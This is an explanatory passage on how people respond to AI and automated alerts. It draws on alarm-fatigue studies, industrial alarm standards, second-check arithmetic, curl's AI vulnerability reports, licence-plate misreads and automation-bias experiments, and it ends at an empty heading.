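In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. For example, when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter of them. The other 10% tended to answer all of the alarms or none.

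Matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes the true alarms from the false ones. Somebody who answers a quarter of the alarms at random catches a quarter of the real dangers. By the cost rule, a person should answer all of the alarms or none, depending on whether answering is worthwhile. The invented detector described earlier raised 1,089 alerts, 90 of them true. A guard who matched would answer about 90 alerts and find only about seven of the 100 real dangers, although the detector had flagged 90 of them. This is a worst case, because the students never faced alarms that unreliable, and a real guard can at least glance at the picture.

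Misses also reduce trust. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared the effects of misses and false alarms. Earlier work by Joachim Meyer had implied that false alarms reduce only compliance (how readily people act on an alert) and that misses reduce only reliance (how far people trust the silence and get on with other work). Dixon and colleagues expected false alarms to reduce both. In their experiment, 32 students steered with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Some had no help, and others had a spoken alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The false-alarm-prone alert caught all 40 gauge failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the miss-prone alert caught only eight failures and raised no false alarms.

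After a true alert, students with the false-alarm-prone version took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 seconds for the miss-prone group. Students with no alerts at all took 0.91 seconds to notice a failure. The false-alarm group still acted on 93% of true alerts, so the harm was mostly delay, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also steered worse than students with perfect alerts even when the system was silent, because they didn't trust the silence, although it always meant safety in their version. Misses did not slow people's responses to alerts.

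Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. This holds for their experiment, but students in the miss-prone group could watch the gauge themselves, and they caught about 95% of the failures that the system missed. No guard can watch thousands of school cameras. When an AI system monitors something that nobody else is watching, nobody catches its misses, and they may well be the worse error.

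### Air traffic controllers and tornadoes

Studies of people at work and at home have had more mixed results. Air traffic controllers get an automatic alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, checked 497 of these alerts at five American facilities against radar records and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alarms were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. The researchers found no sign of a cry-wolf effect, although they compared only five facilities. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

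That last finding also affects how one counts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of such alerts at similar facilities were a nuisance, along with 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates on how long the alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. An alert about a real conflict is still a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with it.

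Tornado warnings go to people who have no radar to check them with. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Other things being equal, areas with a ratio one standard deviation higher had 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. American forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing a warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and Simmons saw merit in this. But the 2009 paper had suggested that accepting more missed tornadoes to get fewer false alarms would not reduce casualties overall.

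Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached a different result by asking 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, in four surveys, what they had done. About 87% of tornado warnings in the respondents' counties had been false, but respondents guessed 39% on average, and their guesses were unrelated to their own county's false alarm rate. That rate also did not predict whether they reported taking shelter or other precautions. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking precautions.

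These results can be reconciled. A county in the survey had only about 12 or 13 warnings in five years, so its false-alarm ratio is imprecise, which can hide a real effect. The surveys also relied on memory and could not include anyone a tornado had killed. Deaths may also be concentrated in a small minority of households. Suppose 10% of households normally ignore a warning, and nearly all the deaths are among them. If false alarms raised that share to 12%, deaths would rise by about a fifth, but a survey could easily miss a change of two percentage points. Lim and colleagues also cite a survey of 804 people by Trainor and colleagues that did find less protective action in counties with more false alarms, although its respondents were no better at estimating the ratio.

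The remaining differences probably depend on how easily people can check an alert and how serious a mistake would be. A controller can look at the radar in seconds, and ignoring a true alert could kill hundreds of people. Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* describes an experiment in which people whose alarm system often raised false alarms re-checked more when the risk was high, after silence as well as after alarms. So distrust can make people check an alert instead of ignoring it, which takes time but does not leave the danger unattended.

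The town of Carnation, Washington, is close to the opposite case. It lies downstream of a dam, and the siren that warns of a dam failure went off falsely eight times between 2020 and 2024. People can't see the dam from home, and leaving town is a lot of trouble. According to Nautilus, residents fleeing the first alarm jammed the roads. After later ones, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. This is one town's experience, but it fits the pattern. A single false alarm need not have this effect. Mackie (2023) advises in *False Alarms and Near Misses* that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false.

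This suggests that distrust of AI alerts will do less harm when checking is quick, as with a picture of a supposed gun, than when each check takes hours, as with a long report about a software flaw.

### Milford Haven and the alarm standards

Oil refineries and chemical plants dealt with floods of alarms long before AI. On July 24, 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and upset several of its processing units. Operators kept one unit, the catalytic cracker, running, but one of its valves was stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind the valve and eventually overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. About five hours after the trouble began, a corroded pipe gave way, and roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The blast injured 26 people, none seriously, partly because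 it was a Sunday and few people were at work.

In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that there were too many alarms, that they were poorly prioritized, and that the screens gave no overview of where the liquid was going. The problem was overload more than distrust, since the operators had every reason to believe something was wrong but could not pick out the alarms that mattered. The regulator recommended limiting alarms to a number that people can monitor and making the safety-critical ones stand out. It also said that a plant's safety should not ultimately depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

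Two documents turned these lessons into routine practice. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association first published its guide EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the International Society of Automation published the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and revised it in 2016. Under ISA-18.2, a signal counts as an alarm only if it requires a timely response from the operator. Other signals may be useful, but they belong on a display or in a log. A team reviews every alarm in the plant and records its likely cause, what the operator should do, how long there is to do it and what happens if the operator doesn't act. The team then sets each alarm's priority based on the time available and the consequences of not acting. About 5% of alarms should have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low.

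Both documents also give target alarm rates, which are benchmarks, not legal limits. ISA-18.2 rates about 150 alarms a day per operator as very likely to be acceptable, and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and says floods should take up less than 1% of the time. EEMUA 191 treats more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as definitely excessive. At Milford Haven, two people faced 250 alarms per ten minutes between them. Measured per person per day, an intensive care nurse in San Francisco with two patients would have had about 374 audible alarms, assuming nobody else handled them.

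### Which rules fit AI alerts

The rule that every alarm needs a defined response transfers best to AI warnings. It could remove alarms like the 4,361 that monitors at Drew and colleagues' hospital sounded for a heart rhythm that needs no treatment according to guidelines. None of those alarms accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The same test should apply to an AI system that flags "concerning" conversations or "unusual" movements on camera. If nobody can say what the recipient should do, the message should go in a log.

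A refinery, however, has a fixed list of alarms whose causes engineers largely understand, while a language model can raise a warning that nobody anticipated. An organization can't write a response to every such warning in advance, but it can define responses by urgency, such as "a person looks at this within five minutes" or "a specialist reads this within a week", and require the model to pick one.

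The limits on alarm rates are harder to adopt. A refinery reduces its alarms by removing those that need no action, with little loss of safety. An AI system that already sends only relevant alerts can usually meet a limit only by raising its threshold or dropping some alerts, which makes it miss more. A limit on the average rate also doesn't prevent bursts. A school district could stay well within a daily limit and still get fifty alerts in ten minutes during a shooting, when it most needs to know which camera to look at. The limits are also designed for organizations that control both the alarms and the people who respond to them. Police forces and open-source maintainers cannot adjust the systems that flood them with reports.

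Where the number of alerts has to come down, organizations can group, rank or suppress them, and each method can hide something real.

Grouping combines alerts that seem to have the same cause. It would help a good deal with clinical software, where Ancker and colleagues found that about a quarter of reminders and almost a third of drug alerts were repeats. But a repeated alert may contain new information if the patient has become worse since the last one. In the table seller's case, once analysts file every "drop table" alert under furniture sales, they will also file an attack that uses the same command there. A group should therefore reopen when something about it changes, such as the source, location or severity.

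When alerts are ranked by seriousness, people may never reach the bottom of the list. In the Swedish hospitals, a quarter of low-severity alarms waited more than 14 minutes for someone to confirm them. Such delays are fine if the ranking is right, but an intruder's early steps in a network can look trivial, and a detector gives its lowest scores to the dangers it recognizes least well. One precaution is to check a small random sample from the bottom of the list. Showing the probability that an alert is real, as well as its rank, also helps. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes research by LeClerc and Joslyn in which people were more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that came with a probability. A guard who knows that only one alert in twelve is real has less reason to feel misled by the other eleven.

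Suppression, which hides or delays an alert, is the riskiest of the three. If the San Francisco monitors had waited 30 seconds before sounding an alarm for ventricular tachycardia, they would have silenced 156 of the 168 true alarms. None of those 156 needed drug treatment, but the other 12 did, and those alarms would have sounded half a minute late. For a less urgent signal that may show the heart is getting too little blood, 91% of alarms lasted no more than a minute. Drew and colleagues recommend letting hospitals set a delay for these alarms.

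An AI system can also learn which alerts to suppress from the ones people dismissed before. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medication alerts, lists this among the proposed remedies for fatigue, but says the evidence shows only that such systems are feasible at single sites. Dismissals are a poor guide to which alerts were false. The clinicians in Ancker's study accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. A system trained on their choices would hide nearly all alerts, including any that the clinicians should have heeded, and nobody would notice the mistake. Under ISA-18.2, when operators silence an alarm temporarily, which the standard calls shelving, the system keeps a record and brings the alarm back after a set time. An AI system's suppression rules should expire in the same way unless someone has checked a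 sample of the alerts they hid.

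## Checking a warning against independent evidence

Raising a threshold or hiding alerts removes false alarms, but it also removes some warnings of real dangers. A second check can remove far more false alarms for each real warning lost, provided it makes different mistakes from the first system.

### The arithmetic of a second check

In the example of ten million chatbot conversations, the software flagged 18 of the 20 real threats, along with about 10,000 harmless conversations. Suppose the company runs a second check, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, on every flagged conversation. If the check's errors are independent of the software's, it confirms about 16 of the 18 threats and about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms. The share of alerts that are real threats rises from 0.18% to about 14%, well above the 4.8% at which a police visit became worthwhile. However, the number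 of missed threats also rises, from two to about four.

Now suppose both systems make many of the same mistakes. For example, half of the false alarms come from novelists drafting murder scenes, and the second system wrongly confirms all 5,000 of them. It also confirms 1% of the other false alarms, so only 0.3% of the surviving alerts are true. The company has paid for a second system that misses two more real threats and provides almost no benefit.

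| | True alerts | False alarms | Share true | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 18 | 10,000 | 0.18% | 2 |
| With an independent check | 16 | 100 | 14% | 4 |
| With a check that repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 16 | 1,090 | 1.5% | 4 |
| With a check that repeats half of the false alarms | 16 | 5,050 | 0.3% | 4 |
| With two independent checks | 15 | 1 | 94% | 5 |

When a check confirms an alert, it multiplies the odds that the alert is true by:

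(share of true alerts it confirms) / (share of false alarms it confirms)

This ratio is 0.90 / 0.01, or 90, for the independent check and 0.90 / 0.505, or about 1.8, for the check that repeats half of the false alarms. The company needed a factor of 28 before sending the police, so police visits are worthwhile only if the check repeats no more than about 2% of the software's false alarms.

The denominator of that fraction is easy to get wrong. Vendors normally measure specificity on ordinary harmless conversations, but the only harmless conversations that reach the check are ones the first system has wrongly flagged, and those are probably harder to classify. The company should therefore test the check on a collection of the first system's false alarms.

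Checking alerts cannot recover the two threats that the software missed. To catch those, the second system would have to read all ten million conversations, and at 99% specificity it would raise about 100,000 false alarms to find one or two more threats. It might find neither if it tended to miss the same kinds of threats as the first system.

New evidence usually provides a more independent check on a warning than a second reader does. A second reader of a transcript, human or machine, still has only the words the user typed, and a reviewer who defers to the software adds little independent judgment. The user's earlier conversations can provide new evidence. For example, if a warning flags a murder scene and those conversations contain eleven previous chapters, the scene is probably fiction.

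### One AI model checking another

A second AI model is the easiest check to add, but it may repeat the first model's mistake. Kim and colleagues found that when two models in a set of 71 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Among 349 models on HuggingFace, a site for sharing models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance, and every pair matched more often than chance. In the smaller set, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

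The company can't use these percentages directly in the calculation above. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, but an alert has only one wrong verdict, so two models that are both wrong about an alert always agree. The company needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is.

Kim and colleagues tested models as judges by using one model's answers as the marking key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it passed the mistakes they had in common. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked correct answers wrong whenever it had answered the question wrong itself. A weak checker could similarly reject some of a strong detector's true alerts. The researchers recommend measuring the errors of each pair of models against known answers. The 2026 studies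 of Colombian law and forecasting suggest that newer models still share many of their mistakes.

A model can also check its own work. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan that someone ran for the curl project with Anthropic's Mythos model. The model re-checked every candidate against the source code and listed five as confirmed vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the maintainers confirmed only one, of low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings already described in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The model's second reading used the same code and, presumably, the same criteria for a vulnerability, whereas the maintainers also knew what curl promises its users.

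A second model can still save reviewers work. In the table, a check that repeats a tenth of the first model's false alarms removes nearly nine in ten of them, or about 8,900 conversations. But 1.5% of the remaining alerts are real, which isn't enough to justify a police visit.

### Testing reports of software flaws

Running the attack that a flaw report describes avoids the problem of models sharing the same errors, because their mistakes don't affect whether the program misbehaves.

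The curl project tried for some time to screen the reporters instead. It had paid for vulnerability reports since April 2019, and by 2025 it was receiving many false ones written with AI. LWN, a news site about open-source software, lists what Stenberg tried. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the project would stop paying for reports on January 31, 2026.

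The false reports dried up within a few months of the payments ending, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn. The models were also improving, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more. The total number of reports kept growing. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg's figure from May of more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate.

Reports now often come with a reproducer, a file or script that triggers the flaw. Writing one used to be difficult, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. As a quick first check, maintainers can run the reproducer, with suitable precautions, before they read hundreds of lines of explanation.

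But a reproducer doesn't prove that a reported vulnerability is real. On November 5, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities with reproducers, and the maintainers have since judged all of them. They found a real problem in 41 (91%) but accepted only five (11%) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The other 36 were ordinary bugs. Of the four remaining reports, three did not describe bugs and one had the issue backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The share accepted as vulnerabilities would probably have been somewhat higher a few months earlier, because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

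These two percentages explain much of the gap between the figures that curl and Anthropic publish. A reproducer tests only whether the program misbehaves, not whether an attacker could gain anything or whether anyone would use the program in the way that triggers the fault. According to Stenberg, AI models often trigger faults through odd combinations of options that real applications are unlikely to use. Judging whether a combination is realistic takes someone who knows how people use the software.

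The six outside security firms that review Anthropic's findings also start by reproducing each flaw. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that by November 2 the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this share includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers will not fix, so it is closer in meaning to curl's 91% than to curl's 11%. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of the project's impact, though a slow one.

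The firms' check matters most for severity, which the model tends to overrate. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also doubts Anthropic's true-positive rate, because its public ledger then listed 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. Those counts are weaker evidence, because a duplicate can still describe a real bug, and Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new entry.

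Outsiders can't yet check most of this. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). The ledger partly meets this objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full details. Anyone can use it later to confirm that the company did not change the details, though not that the finding was right.

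Human checking has also failed to keep pace with the models. In February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws, and people had validated every one, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). By November, 3,225 reports, 63% of those sent to maintainers, had gone out without the firms checking them, some because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

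But maintainers can't safely ignore the flood of reports. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl brought its October release forward because one of the reports described a high-severity flaw, only the third since 2021. Since October 26, the project has asked people to report lower-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. It still takes reports of serious flaws privately, because attackers can read public reports too.

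### Wrong licence-plate alerts

Police can check a licence-plate alert in minutes, but they have sometimes acted on one without checking it. Cameras from companies such as Flock Safety photograph passing cars, and software compares each plate with a "hot list" of stolen or wanted vehicles. An alert can be false because the software misread the plate or because the list is wrong, and a check that catches one error may miss the other.

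The Roseville Police Department in California reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles from its AI license plate cameras and found that 1,011 of them, or 71%, were misreads. Carscoops' *This City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong*, citing records that Business Insider obtained, dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024.

Techdirt's headline, *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*, changes this claim. The 71% is the share of alerts that were false, and the cameras may misread a far smaller share of plates. Suppose a camera reads a million plates, including those of 100 stolen cars, and mistakes 250 others for the plates of stolen cars. About 71% of the alerts would be false, although only one reading in 4,000 caused a false alarm.

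Flock says its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions, which is compatible with Roseville's count. But if errors occur at random, even a camera that reads 96% of characters correctly would still get at least one character wrong on about a quarter of seven-character plates.

Flock blames Roseville's results on older hardware and on cameras that the city mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends. In one case, the software repeatedly read a 9 on an innocent driver's plate as an 8. The repeated alerts were not extra evidence against the driver, because the same misreading caused them all. Roseville's review covered only alerts, so it doesn't measure how many stolen cars passed the cameras without triggering one.

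The department says none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher must compare the photograph with the listed plate and call the agency that listed the car to ask whether it is still wanted. Officers must then see the actual plate and read it back to the dispatcher. California does not require this verification, according to TechSpot.

The call to the other agency matters because a correctly read plate can still lead to a false alarm. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers alerts in Los Angeles police cars during August and September 2025. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched but later found that the car was not stolen, so comparing the plates again would not have prevented the error. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of stolen vehicles. Some police cars carry two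 camera systems that both raise an alert for the same plate. Two matching alerts make a misreading less likely, but they are not evidence that the hot list is up to date.

404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported the 161 alerts as 161 innocent people pulled over. But the inspector general counted alerts and found that the department did not fully record how officers responded, so there may have been fewer stops. Any stops could have been frightening, because officers often treat such a match as a high-risk stop, calling for backup and air support and ordering the driver out of the car. Department policy requires officers to try to verify the alert first, but according to 404 Media they often don't.

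Some false matches occur because the threshold for a match is deliberately low. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Flock's explanation of an alert in which the listed plate was 34 DTM and the car's was 34 10 DTM. Police often start with only part of a plate, so the system counts partial matches, and Flock tells officers to compare the two plates themselves. This approach is reasonable if officers make the comparison. In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, the software read a 7 as a 2. *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* (da Costa) reports that police stopped the driver, Brandon Upchurch, and a police dog attacked him, which led to a $35,000 settlement. Comparing the car's plate with the listed number would have revealed the mistake.

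People sometimes skip a check even when they have time for it. In 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded a car reviewer in a Range Rover that a plate-reading system had wrongly marked as stolen (Hoggard, 2026, *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*). They had been tracking the car for days, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), an advocacy group that is suing over plate readers. The institute's list of such cases shows that these mistakes happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often, since nobody compiles the alerts that officers checked and dropped.

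### Grading the source and the content

Intelligence services judge the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of what it reports. Many use the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed around the start of the Second World War and NATO later adopted. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the content.

| Source | Content |
|---|---|
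| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

An implausible story from a trusted informant might get A5, while a known liar's story that others have confirmed would get E1. A grade of 1 should require independent sources, because otherwise a rumour that three informants heard from the same person would count as confirmed.

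An AI system can also be given a reliability letter, and its record is often easier to count than a human informant's. But the letter has to be specific to a kind of claim. Based on the November batch alone, Anthropic's scanner would get a B for finding real problems in curl and a D or E for identifying vulnerabilities. The letter also has to be specific to a place, because the share of alerts that are true depends on the base rate. Roseville's cameras would get a D for their alerts in 2023 and 2024, but newer cameras in another city might get a higher grade. A new version of a model should start at F, for unknown reliability, until someone has checked enough of its alerts, which may never happen if the danger is very rare.

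The number should depend on evidence from outside the system. A model's statement that a finding is "confirmed" is part of the report, and agreement among ten copies of the model still counts as one source. If a model passes on a tip from a person, the analyst should grade that person as well. Where an organization has counted true and false alerts, it should give the percentage that were true alongside the letter, since people may disagree about what "usually reliable" means.

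### An order for the checks

These checks work best in roughly this order, which puts the quick ones first and avoids spending time on evidence from a faulty source.

1. **Is the channel working?** Somebody should make sure that the camera is in focus, the clock is right and the alert is not a duplicate. If the channel is faulty, the alert is worth little, but so is the system's silence. Someone still has to look for the danger another way.
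2. **Is this test data?** The alert may come from a drill, a software test or an old record that nobody removed. The person to ask is whoever put the data into the system, as Roseville's dispatchers do when they call the agency that listed a car.
3. **Does the raw evidence show it?** The reviewer should look at the photograph, read the conversation or run the reproducer, and check the time and place. In San Diego, Hugo Parra spent nearly a month in jail over an attempted carjacking after a camera flagged a friend's car. According to Landes, in *When Flock Cameras Become Judge and Jury*, the camera had recorded the car five miles from the scene, 23 seconds after the police chase ended. To get there in time, it would have had to travel at nearly 800 miles an hour. This account rests on a legal claim that the city denied.
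4. **Does a different kind of source agree?** A teacher in the corridor can say whether a student is carrying a gun or a clarinet, and a blood test can support or weaken a sepsis score. Missile-warning crews compare satellites with radar for the same reason. A source that finds nothing counts against the alert only if it would probably have noticed the danger.

The order of the checks can change when a later one is faster, such as when a guard can glance at the picture. If time runs out, an unfinished check is not evidence for or against the alert, and whoever receives the alert next needs to know which checks are unfinished.

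## Automation bias in the people who review alerts

A check on an alert is useful only if the reviewer carries it out. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a false alarm when available evidence would have shown it was false. An omission error is missing a danger because the machine raised no alert.

Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent more than five months in jail because of a commission error, as Vagle (2026) recounts in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*. Facial-recognition software had linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. Officers arrested her in July 2025, and a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. Lipps had never been to North Dakota and could prove she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. According to Vagle, police would readily have discovered this if they had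 investigated before the arrest.

Omission errors attract less notice because there is no alert to investigate. They are also easy to make. Most of the invented detector's alerts were false, but when it gave no alert, it was right 99.99% of the time. A guard could learn to doubt the alerts and still rely completely on their absence, although the students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment came to distrust both.

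### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and traced both errors to attention. People monitor a machine poorly when they also have manual tasks, because those tasks compete for the same attention. They look less often at the evidence the machine is supposed to monitor. As long as the machine is right, skipping a check does no harm, so each skipped check makes the next one seem less necessary. Some people look at evidence that contradicts the machine and still don't take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

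If this account is right, people will check a reliable machine less than an unreliable one. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better detector can still be worth having. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of an old detector's 1,000 false alarms but only half of a new one's 100. The number they act on would fall from 100 to 50, a twofold improvement, although the number of false alarms fell tenfold.

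### Experiments on over-trust

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended what to do. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their instruments did better, with much higher response rates.

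*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared performance on the same events with and without an aid, and found that people with the aid did modestly better when it worked properly. It also concluded that having the aid, not a general tendency to be complacent, caused the omission errors. So whether an aid like this helps overall depends on how often it fails and how bad those failures are.

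In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether knowing more about AI protects people from automation bias. They showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

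People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The lower figure for the most experienced group is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Because changing an answer is right when the advice is right, these figures show how readily people deferred to the AI, not how often deferring led to a mistake.

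Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier pictures, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

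The cadets' training, which includes working with AI, may explain the difference. But the cadets also did much better in the practice rounds, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely above chance. The researchers adjusted for this, but they had surveyed the public three years before the cadets, and there was no comparison group of cadets without the training.

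According to the same study, both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this is doubtful evidence that people distrusted the AI far more often than they over-trusted it. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change.

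Doctors are more like the people who review real alerts. In a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

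Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% of the time with flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the reasoning score on those cases may have fallen by closer to 28 points.

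That gap overstates the harm from bad advice, because the comparison group received good advice rather than none. Physicians working alone might have scored somewhere between the two groups. Every physician in the trial was trained, so the results can't show whether the course helped. But they do show that doctors can still make many mistakes after 20 hours of training, even with other references and about 12 minutes for each case.

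### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect need investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced software that gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and nobody noticed for some time. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to the end of 2017.

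The screeners avoided many omission errors. When the software showed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, they sent almost 60% of the cases for investigation, compared with about 30% of other cases in the same range. These decisions appear to have been good, since after investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low and to 15% of the others.

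Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. The software labelled the highest-scoring cases "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases with that label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign that screeners corrected overestimates in cases below the top scores.

The screeners investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before the software arrived and 71% afterwards, so they did use the scores, and wrong scores could have misled them. The study does have two weaknesses. Most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and the study treated a score as correct if it matched what the software would have calculated with the right data. Even with the right data, the software could be wrong about a child.

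The screeners had information and experience that the students and physicians lacked. They had the phone call itself, which the software never used, and they presumably heard much of it before looking at the score. They could also open the county's records, which still showed the correct information when the software had read it as zero. They had done the job for years without a score, so they knew how to read those records.

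Access to the evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the flight students also had working instruments and failed to use them. The screeners' experience, and a job that made them listen to the evidence anyway, probably mattered at least as much. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after the software arrived would do as well. If not, a county's safeguard could weaken slowly as experienced staff retire, even with no change in the software or the rules.

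How much reviewers trust an alert may also depend on whether it concerns a checkable fact or a prediction of behavior. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most studies of automation bias involve a fact that people could in principle check, such as whether an engine has failed. People more often distrust software when it predicts what somebody will do. By that reasoning, a reviewer might defer too much to a gun detector and too little to a score for a user's risk of violence.

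### Remedies and their costs

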